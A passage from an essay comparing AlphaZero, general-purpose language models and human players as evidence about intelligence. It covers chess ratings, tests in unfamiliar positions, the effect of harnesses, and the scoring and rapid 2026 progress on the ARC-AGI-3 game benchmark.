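A drop in performance after a change is therefore weak evidence by itself that a player never understood the game, because it would also count against expert bridge players. The size of the drop still matters, and no experts in these experiments failed as completely as the Atari agents that could not cross an empty road.

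### What each adaptation cost

AlphaZero originally trained on chess for nine hours and made 700,000 updates, according to VentureBeat. At the same speed and on the same 5,000 or so processors, the million updates for a new version would take about 13 hours, or 64,000 processor-hours. If the number of games grew in proportion, it would rise from 44 million to about 63 million per version.

Another calculation gives a higher number. A million updates with 4,096 positions each use about 4.1 billion samples. Tomašev and colleagues used an average of 0.12 samples for each position played, which implies 34 billion positions. If each game lasts 68 moves by each side, the median for ordinary chess in the later account, the total is about 250 million games. Playing them at the original speed would take about two days. The researchers describe simulating decades of human play within a day, which fits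 the lower estimate better.

The grandmasters in Chennai must have had very little practice without castling, since this was the first tournament played that way. But comparing AlphaZero's millions of games with their handful exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the grandmasters had played ordinary chess for years, whereas AlphaZero started from scratch and had to learn again how to use a knight. A fairer test would start from the network trained on ordinary chess and count the games it needs to learn to play well without castling.

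The two kinds of learner also reached different levels. Kramnik thinks people would need years of practice to settle the best principles for early play without castling. He expects opening theory as deep as today's to take decades to develop, even with the help of chess programs. AlphaZero may have reached a comparable level in 13 hours. People needed far fewer games to play competently, but AlphaZero was far faster if the goal is to play at the highest level. Which learner looks better can therefore depend on the required skill *θ* in Chollet's formula and on whether we measure experience in games or time.

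### Which thing is being judged

A grandmaster who switches to chess without castling learns the new rule, works out its consequences, and plays. With AlphaZero, engineers code the rule, training adapts the network to its consequences, and the trained network plays with the help of search. Much of the disagreement between the two readings arises because "AlphaZero" can refer to the training procedure, the network, the search, or all of them together.

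Someone who holds the performance reading usually judges the trained network, because that is what wins games. Each network is presumably superhuman at its own version of chess, but it learns nothing from further games, so it shows no intelligence on the efficiency reading. If both sides judged only the network, they would disagree about little except whether to call its skill intelligence.

By contrast, the training procedure produced strong play in ordinary chess and apparently in nine altered versions, without anyone having to supply new strategies. This is evidence of adaptability, which a match between programs that are no longer learning cannot provide. A defender of the performance reading can point to the range of versions AlphaZero mastered, and a defender of the efficiency reading to the tens of millions of games it needed each time. They would agree that AlphaZero can adapt, but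 still disagree about whether needing so many games matters when they are easy to generate.

Chollet's definition also measures the learning system. But his formula, taken literally, gives AlphaZero's learning system almost no credit for any of the nine versions, because the engineers coded the new rules into it before training.

A grandmaster needs only to be told that castling is forbidden. AlphaZero's training procedure does not detect a rule change or restart itself, so the closest match to a grandmaster is the procedure and its engineers together. The engineers had little to do for these chess variants because they already had a fast, exact simulator of chess and only had to edit its list of legal moves. They would have much more to do if nobody knew the rules, or if people could not write them as code.

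## General-purpose language models playing games

AlphaZero's engineers had to edit its code before it could play chess without castling. Anyone can explain this rule change to a general-purpose language model in one sentence, as they would to a grandmaster. Developers first train such a model, which is a neural network, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the same network, with its weights unchanged, can write code, explain a tax form and play chess.

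The programs in earlier sections owed their skill to practice or knowledge that developers arranged for one game at a time. A general-purpose language model is not built for chess, but its pretraining text contains rulebooks, strategy guides and game records. If such a model plays chess well, Chollet's complaint that developers "bought" the skill may therefore still apply.

### What "never trained for it" can mean

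When people say that a model never trained for a game, they may mean only that its developers did not reward it for winning. Its pretraining text may still have included millions of recorded games. A stronger claim is that the text contained no records of the game. A still stronger claim is that it contained nothing about the game or anything like it, which could be true only if the game was secret or not yet invented when training ended.

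Chess meets at most the first condition. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, all between players rated 1800 or higher, according to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024). So someone at OpenAI chose the games for their quality. Outsiders don't know what most later models were pretrained on, or whether their developers also trained them to play chess afterwards.

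Whether pretraining counts as priors or as experience depends on when we start measuring, and the choice can change the result. The slow learner in the worked example started with 200 of the solution's 1,000 bits and saw another 500 bits four times. Experience counts only the bits it still lacked at each showing, which came to 500 + 400 + 300 + 100 = 1,300, so its ratio was 0.3 / (0.2 + 1.3) = 0.20. Suppose those four showings happened during pretraining and we start measuring afterwards. The 500 bits then belong to the priors, so *P* is 0.7. If the model plays without further practice, *E* is 0 and the ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, the same as the fast learner's. Chollet's formula counts each bit of prior knowledge once, however many times the system saw it, so when pretraining is treated as priors, the ratio doesn't reflect how slowly the model learned during it.

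To predict how a finished model will cope with its next game, we should count only the experience it gets after pretraining. If we want to compare the training method with a human childhood, we should also count the pretraining text, but only the part relevant to the game, as we would with childhood experience. Either way, a model that plays its first game of chess well has not shown that it learns chess efficiently, because it may have done nearly all its learning beforehand.

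### Chess from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and people soon discovered that it could play chess. Carlini, a computer scientist and casual player who lost to it, thought everyone should be very surprised, because it was designed to write English text. Slatton (2023) estimated its rating at about 1800 and saw it make no illegal moves. He had earlier reported that GPT models could not play chess, after GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

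*Debunking the Chessboard* describes hundreds of further games. It puts the model's rating at about 1750 and reports that the model could play whole games legally even after strange openings, which it is unlikely to have memorised. However, the model made illegal moves in 16% of games. On the public leaderboard chessbenchllm, 99.6% of its moves are legal at the first attempt. The two figures are consistent, because an error rate of 0.4% per move gives about a 15% chance of at least one illegal move over 40 moves.

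Slatton suspected that the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant had made the other models worse at chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues whatever text it receives, so it can play by continuing the record of an unfinished game. Slatton's explanation is plausible because GPT-4 played poorly even though its training data also included strong players' games. A model may contain knowledge about a game that does not show in its usual answers.

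Chat models continued to play badly for some time. Saplin had models of the GPT-4o generation play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. None won a game, although they could ask for a list of legal moves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best rating was 758, about the level of an average online player, at a time when similar models did very well on mathematics and programming tests. Some models in that study lost only because they gave too many invalid replies or took too many conversational turns. None of the 13 models in *ChessArena* (2026) could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

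The newest models are much stronger. These are some of chessbenchllm's ratings in November 2026:

| Player | Reasoning setting | Released | Rating | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | medium | February 2026 | 2037 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
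| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | none | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | extra high | April 2026 | 501 | 55 | 96.8% |
| Random legal moves | – | – | 400 (fixed) | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | none | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |

The scale approximates ratings for slow games on the website Lichess. The leader has played 13 games, so its rating has a wide margin of error, from 2038 to 2449. The rating corresponds to roughly 2130 in international tournament play, which is the level of a strong club player and well below a grandmaster. GPT-4 can rate below a player that picks moves at random because a second illegal move loses the game, and the random player picks only from legal moves.

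Much of the improvement comes from reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Gemini 3 Flash rates 328 with minimal reasoning, 649 with low and 1866 with medium. Its weights are the same at each setting, so the gain of about 1,500 points came from more computation per move. After three years of general progress, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the strongest model that does not reason, about 1,000 points above the next best. Later models' training has not reproduced whatever made it good at chess.

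Chess strength also does not closely track general progress among reasoning models. GPT-5.5 came out five months after GPT-5.1, yet it rates 501 at its highest setting, compared with 1430 for GPT-5.1 at its high setting. Both played dozens of games, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI may have changed the training data or how the model divides its effort. A chess rating is a poor guide to these models' other abilities, much as it is for serious human players.

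Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run a competition called Game Arena, which began with chess in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, as Chessdom reports, but Google's own models later rose to the top of the rankings. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a rating of 1415, about 101 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. With that lead, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview should score about 64% of the points in games between the two. Google's models also hold most of the top places on chessbenchllm, so their success is not limited to the company's own competition.

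That rating does not contradict the higher one in the table. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that a third leaderboard gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 1874 in the same month. The three leaderboards use different opponents and rules, and a rating predicts results only against players on the same scale. Comparing 1415 with a human rating of 1415 would be a mistake unless the scale were anchored to human results, as chessbenchllm's is.

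### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Ratings from complete games combine a model's play in openings it has read about with its play in positions that nobody has reached before. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) separated the two in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They gave models 1,500 positions, one at a time, and asked for the best move in each.

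A third of the positions were familiar ones that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For another third, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and kept only positions that were not in the database. For the rest, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Ordinary chess rules applied throughout.

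They used Stockfish to measure, in pawns, how much each move worsened the player's position. An illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns, the maximum.

| Model, with minimal or no reasoning | Measure | Familiar | After random moves | Randomly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| | average loss, in pawns | 0.14 | 2.07 | 7.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
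| | average loss, in pawns | 0.35 | 4.34 | 8.30 |

Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern in three generations of GPT models. Even when they left out illegal moves, no model chose better than random play in positions with randomly placed pieces unless it reasoned at length. In familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves worsened its position about a quarter as much as random legal moves did.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, since a bishop moves the same way wherever it stands. A player who had learned the rule, rather than just the common moves, should still follow it in a strange position. The result for Gemini supports this. The result for Claude is less clear, because 14.4% of its answers were not written as valid chess moves, and the researchers counted these as illegal too. Claude's illegal-move rate averages about 30% over the three groups,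 so almost half of its failures may have been notation errors.

Random positions may also make it harder to choose legal moves. The researchers excluded positions in which the player who had just moved was in check, but the player about to move could be. A player in check must get out of it, so most otherwise normal moves are illegal. Check may be far more common with many pieces scattered over the board than it is in the opening. Testing human players on the same positions would settle how much this matters, but the study did not do this.

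The ratio of a player's average losses in different groups of positions is a poor measure of how well it generalizes, because mistakes lose more in some positions than in others. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 16 times as much per move in randomly placed positions as in familiar ones. But Leela Chess Zero, an engine descended from AlphaZero's method, lost about 14 times as much in its worst group as in its best, and it still played very well in the worst group, losing only about half a pawn per move. The comparison with random play avoids most of this problem.

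More reasoning helped in every type of position. With reasoning set to a moderate level, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 8.5 pawns to 3.0 in positions with randomly placed pieces and from about 0.5 to 0.12 in familiar ones. It wrote about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or some 50 pages, to choose a move in a random position, compared with about 3,400 tokens in a familiar one.

Pleiss and colleagues point out that the proportional improvement was smaller for unfamiliar positions, and smaller still per token. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. The data also fit a model that works out consequences step by step and often makes mistakes in complicated positions. An improvement of more than five pawns per move in positions that nobody has discussed is hard to attribute to memory alone.

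The two models in the table were also at a great disadvantage. Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning rates 328 on chessbenchllm, below random play. The study shows that models answering almost immediately depend heavily on familiar patterns, but it tells us less about the version of the same model that rates 1866. Pleiss and colleagues found that progress slowed between GPT generations, but for the same reason, that finding does not describe chess by models that reason. GPT-5 at a medium setting rates 1085, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, rates 1864.

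*Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 puzzles from the research institute Epoch AI, tests models on positions that are new but look more natural. A program plays six random moves for each side, lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, and looks for positions where Stockfish missed the only good move. It discards those with an obvious capture. When the puzzles were published in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of them.

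Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%, and the lowest score was 40%, from a player with an online rating of 2000. Their puzzles were slightly harder than average, at least for AI models, so all five probably did better than the best model of the time. With only 20 puzzles each, the differences between individual players mean little. The players took two to seven minutes per puzzle, while each model could write up to a million tokens.

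None of these tests changes the rules of chess. A model that plays badly in a strange position may have learned the rules incompletely, or it may have learned them fully but calculate poorly. Changing a rule would help distinguish these explanations. If researchers told a model that knights now move like bishops, they could count how often it still moved a knight the old way and check whether those errors disappeared when it had more time to reason.

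### What the harness contributes

A language model only reads and writes, so it needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model the position, keeps its notes, supplies any tools and carries out its moves. A score therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the harness.

The chessbenchllm harness gives the model the position in standard notation, a text drawing of the board, all the moves so far, and the model's own earlier reasoning. The model replies with one move. If the move is illegal, the harness reports the error and lets the model try again. In Saplin's harness, the model could ask for the board or the legal moves before it chose, but it never saw the game history. Jacobs reports in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete in public* that models in the first Game Arena event received no list of legal moves and could not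 use a chess engine.

These choices can greatly change the result. The preprint version, *ChessArena* (2025), reports that the model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made legal moves 74.4% of the time without a list of legal moves and 97.6% with one. In both cases, 51.4% of its moves were among the best. The list seems to have helped the model follow the rules and the answer format without improving its judgement of positions.

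o3 had more trouble with the reply format than with the rules. In the standard mode, the software could not read 51.1% of its replies, while only 1.6% were illegal moves. In another mode, the unreadable share fell to 7.4%. Counting unreadable replies and illegal moves together would wrongly suggest that o3 barely knew how the pieces moved.

Epoch AI found a related problem in its puzzles. Several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting a move, and the scoring counted this as a wrong answer. In October 2026, Epoch introduced a harness that shows the model how many tokens remain, prompts it to continue if it stops early, and finally prompts it for an immediate answer. The wording of the prompt also affects play. Willison describes experiments in which three examples of valid answers greatly improved a model's chess, and having the model repeat the whole game so far before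 choosing a move also helped.

No harness that connects a language model to a game is neutral. A person at a chessboard doesn't have to decode notation to see the pieces or describe a move in a set format for it to count. A harness that removes these obstacles for a model makes the comparison with people fairer. Listing the legal moves goes further, because it gives the model part of what a chess player has to know.

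AlphaZero had the same help, because its built-in rules kept it from choosing an illegal move. Leela Chess Zero made no illegal moves in any of the 1,500 positions for the same reason, so this result doesn't show whether its network understands the rules better than Gemini does. A fair comparison would require giving the language model a list of legal moves too, or making the chess network choose without one.

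A harness has much more to do in a video game. Claude, Gemini and GPT models have all publicly played Pokémon, a series of long role-playing games. A harness for such a game can turn the picture into text, map the places already visited, and summarise old notes when they become too long for the model to read. It can also calculate a route to any square the model names, so the model only has to decide where to go, whereas a human player also has to work out how to get there.

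If one model finishes a game in half as many steps as another, the reason may be its own planning or a route-finding tool that a programmer supplied. Hours are no better as a measure, since they depend on how fast the AI company's computers produce text. Comparing either measure with a person's also requires deciding what counts as one step. A harness may count a long walk as a single step, although a person needs dozens of button presses to complete it.

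Researchers can still partly separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They can run several models in the same harness, or run one model several times while removing one tool at a time. They can also replace the model with random choices, as chessbenchllm does with its random player, to see how well the harness performs without a model. But a tool's value may depend on the model using it, since a weak model may be unable to use a map that helps a strong one.

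Developers can also adjust a harness after watching a model fail, for example by adding a warning about walls if the model keeps walking into the same one. As with the tuning of Atari agents, what the developers learned from the game then becomes part of the system's priors, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

### Broader and weaker than dedicated programs

Language models play games that have almost nothing in common, whereas AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go or discuss its moves. In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, in which a team of villagers has to identify the hidden werewolves through conversation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in both chess and Werewolf, and that in Werewolf they noticed contradictions between what players claimed and how they voted. The Aggregate Digest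 lists other Game Arena rankings, in which GPT-5.4 was second at Four in a Row and Claude Opus 4.6 was second at two-player poker.

These rankings compare models with one another, so they don't show how any of them would do against people. Experienced human players might easily deceive the model that ranks first at Werewolf. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says that the Gemini models' written reasoning about chess uses familiar ideas such as king safety. Those ideas are common in chess guides, and a model can write about king safety without choosing its move for that reason.

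At any one game, dedicated programs remain far ahead of language models. Eubos, the strongest chess engine on chessbenchllm, has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other, though it is much weaker than Stockfish or AlphaZero. According to chessbenchllm, language models will probably do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding a weakness and using it repeatedly. Nobody has tested this at scale, but people have beaten the Go program KataGo by repeatedly exploiting a weakness.

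On the performance reading, whether a language model is more intelligent than AlphaZero depends on whether breadth counts. If intelligence means superhuman skill in one domain, AlphaZero qualifies and a language model rated 2200 at chess does not. Legg and Hutter's version, which rewards success across many environments, would almost certainly rank the language model higher, because it can attempt thousands of tasks on which a chess network would score nothing. On that view, the move from dedicated programs to language models is a clear gain in intelligence, even though the language models play worse chess.

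Judging intelligence by learning efficiency gives a less definite answer. A language model can start playing a game without practice, which none of the game-trained agents in the earlier sections could usefully do. It can also adapt a little while its weights stay frozen. When the harness reports an illegal move, the report is added to the text the model reads, so the model can choose a different move on its second attempt. AlphaZero's frozen network cannot use corrections this way. But unless the harness saves notes, the language model carries nothing over from one game to the next.

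Chess is one of the best-documented games in the world. Language models that answer without reasoning first play well in the kinds of positions their training data covers thoroughly and badly in those it covers thinly, as one would expect if most of their skill came from pretraining. Models play much better when they reason before moving, which shows that they can also get more out of what they know by working on it for longer. A chess rating does not distinguish either of these abilities from the ability to learn a new game from a small amount of play.

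Even chess without castling would be a doubtful test of learning. AlphaZero's games and Kramnik's comments on them have been public since 2020, so a current model may have read that kings take longer to reach safety without castling. A player in Chennai in January 2020 would still have had to discover this by playing.

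## Novelty: games that nobody could practise

A test of learning efficiency needs tasks that no model can have been trained on and no developer can have prepared for. Chollet published a first set of such tasks, ARC-AGI-1, with his definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and that language models did poorly until they learned to reason at length in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The winner of that year's competition solved 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the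 first set and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's list of results.

Some of that progress probably came from practice. The puzzles in the official tests were secret, but developers knew what kind to expect. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence includes a trial in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. Solving a secret puzzle of a familiar kind requires only local generalization, so the foundation decided to make its next hidden tasks also differ in kind from the published ones.

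### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The prompt for a language model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only describes how to reply.

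The games rely on core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and collide. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later ones combine several rules that the player has to discover. The developers checked that random play would almost never get past the later levels.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models through their companies' servers and reserves another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and work differently.

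ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco to play the games. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. A game entered the test only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished every level.

ARC Prize means only this when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. In the public set, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%, even on the easier games.

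### Counting moves

The score depends on how many moves a player needs on first meeting a level. Thinking, taking notes and using tools don't count as moves. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If people need 10 moves to finish a level and the model needs 14, the model scores (10/14)², or about 51%. It scores 25% with 20 moves, 1% with 100, and zero if it doesn't finish the level.

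A model can earn at most 115% for one level, so that a lucky trick on one level doesn't distort the result. (The paper's formula squares the cap of 1.15, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games.) Later levels count for more because they require more understanding. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Suppose that people need 10 moves on each of five levels, and that a model needs 10, 10, 14 and 20 moves on the first four and never finishes the last. Its score for the game is

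(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.51 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. However fast it was on the first four levels, it could not get more than 10/15, or 67%, because a game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records changes to two of these rules on 14 April 2026. The human baseline changed from the second-best player's number of moves to the median player's on each level, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize had found a level where one unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best players. It had also noticed that a person could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%. It reports that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

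The new baseline is less demanding than the old one, but it still doesn't represent an average player, because ARC Prize's scoring rules take the median only of the people who completed the level. In the game su15, three of 13 people got past the fourth level, so the baseline for the five remaining levels comes from the second-fastest of those three.

ARC Prize's statement that a score of 100% means a model was at least as efficient as the median person on every level is slightly too strong, because a model can earn more than 100% on some levels and make up for a lower score on another. For example, a model that earns 115% on each of the first four of five levels can take 23 moves on the last, where people take 20, and still get 100% for the game.

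### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize's launch announcement (2026) put the best AI systems at 0.26%. After the rescoring, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
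| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
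| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% |

ARC Prize's list omits the harness used for each score. For GPT-6 it shows the higher of the two results, so the scores below that row may not be comparable with those from July. The Brazilian site TecStudio reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and that its users were complaining of faults.

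Scores on the grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) were a poor predictor of scores on the games (ARC-AGI-3). Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, are two percentage points apart on the puzzles but about 70 apart on the games. Different harnesses could explain some of the gap, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved more than 90% of the puzzles while scoring under 8% on the games. Both tests are supposed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so these results are evidence against treating learning efficiency as a single quantity that one test can measure.

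ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level. These figures must come from runs with the better harness, since a model that beat the median person on 96% of levels would score far more than 62.7%.

ARC Prize observed that Astra described how each game worked in compact logical rules, using its own shorthand, and used these rules to keep track of the game and plan moves. EMPA did something similar in the games of coloured blocks, but its designers had supplied the language for its descriptions and a list of the objects on the screen. The harness mattered so much because Astra's weights stayed the same throughout, and whatever it learned about a game was in the text and reasoning that the harness carried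 from one turn to the next.

### The two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. At each turn, the model receives the state of the game and any notes it saved, but not the rest of its earlier reasoning. If it worked out on turn 12 that blue blocks open doors but didn't write this down, it has to work it out again.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning from one turn to the next. When the record grows too long, the harness compresses it instead of truncating it. OpenAI had argued for both features that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the public game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both features.

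Chollet accepted part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness that was made for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to all of a company's customers. Live Science describes the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. The adapter adds no hints about the games, so it meets Chollet's condition.

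Astra's best run was also cheaper with the adapter, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 with the Standard harness, or about $342 and $475 for each of the 55 games. Even $342 is more than people received for a whole session. With the Standard harness, more reasoning made the test cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and the harness called the model less often. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,090.

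TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with the reasoning setting at "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A model that retains its earlier reasoning apparently needs little extra reasoning per move in these games.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol requires the same harness for both, and on the Standard harness they scored 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW points out that many reports instead set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with the newer harness, so the gain is large either way. For comparing Astra with people, the adapter seems fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago and the participants in San Francisco did not have to play from notes.

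Results on the public games are much less trustworthy because anyone can study those games and write advice about them into a harness. To show this, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. TNW mentions that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness from Nvidia, but this is Nvidia's own result on public games, not a verified score on hidden ones.

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of tr87 but left it at 0% in bp35. The foundation concludes that such gains don't carry over to games the designers haven't seen, but tr87 wasn't one of the three games, so the harness did carry over to a new game, though not reliably.

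### The critics' case

When the test came out, critics focused on the low scores, saying that the squared penalty made models look worse than they were. Without squaring, a model that needs twice as many moves as a person would get 50% for the level instead of 25%. ARC Prize replies that 50% is too generous and would blur the difference between nearly human play and clearly worse play.

The squaring makes very low scores hard to interpret. In games with five levels, two models with quite different abilities could both average 0.5%. One might finish the first level at human pace in one game out of 13 and complete nothing else. The other might finish the first level of every game and the second level of almost half of them, using five times as many moves as people.

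To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The foundation expects this to make hardly any difference, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model has to finish each level to reach the next, so one that needs 60 moves where people need 10 never reaches the later levels, even if it would have learned the game by then.

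Critics had a better case against the original baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted at the launch that people and machines were scored on different scales. The 100% for people meant that somebody could finish every game, while a model's score depended on how its moves compared with those of the second-best player out of ten. The April revision largely answered this objection by switching to the median, which still leaves out everyone who got stuck.

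Critics also complained that people had better instructions. ARC Prize says that people and models got the same prompt and the same list of actions, and neither learned who was testing them. The information may still have been easier for people to use, because they see separate objects at a glance, while a model has to find them among 4,096 cells.

*DiG-bench* (2026) tests this by imitating five of the public games in short strings of text. People no longer needed fewer steps than machines in these versions, so vision may explain part of the early gap between them. The evidence is limited because some puzzles are spatial and the text versions could not copy them exactly. ARC Prize replies that a model that can score 97% in tr87 with the right harness must be able to read the screen.

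None of these objections casts doubt on the high scores, because a model that reaches 99.9% despite a squared penalty and an unfamiliar way of viewing the games has done well by a strict standard. Two other objections apply to high scores as well as low ones.

The benchmark's score counts only moves, not computation. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this choice "opinionated" and defends it on the grounds that moves are what people and machines have in common. The choice fits Chollet's formula, which also leaves out computation. It fits less well with ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which says that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". ARC Prize does publish the cost of each run beside the score, so readers can take computation into account. People were still ahead of Astra on cost.

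The other objection is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. People had submitted nearly a million attempts at the public games by mid-April, and a company can make its own games in the same style. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this a form of overfitting and says that the official leaderboard will try to discount it, which is hard because ARC Prize doesn't control what developers train their models on. The difference between the public and hidden games and the rule against special harnesses offer some protection. However, ARC Prize tests commercial models on the hidden games through the companies' own servers, which it admits creates a small risk of leaks. It tested a series of models this way between March and November.

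The outside evidence is ambiguous. TNW reports that at Astra's launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A large improvement in Astra's general ability to learn might be expected to raise that score somewhat, but such an index largely measures what a model already knows and can do, not how efficiently it learns. Astra could have jumped on the games and not on the index whether OpenAI had improved its ability to learn or had trained it on puzzle games.

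### What a near-perfect score commits one to

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. Astra learned hidden games in about half as many moves as the median person, yet Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

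Lukas Donkers, the first game developer on the project, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but failing it meant that AGI had not. The article was published while the best scores were still very low, so the foundation's staff did not invent this limit to explain away high ones. ARC Prize's reason is that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the world. Chollet's definition supports this, because it measures intelligence only over a stated range of tasks.

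A defender of the efficiency reading still has to concede that Astra's result differs from a championship score in a fixed game, because the rules were hidden, the levels were new, and the score rewarded quick learning. Unless the training covered games very much like these, Astra in its harness learns efficiently across short, turn-based puzzle games, and by Chollet's definition that is intelligence over that range. This also counts heavily against the view he held in 2019, that neural networks perform well only where their training examples densely cover the possible situations.

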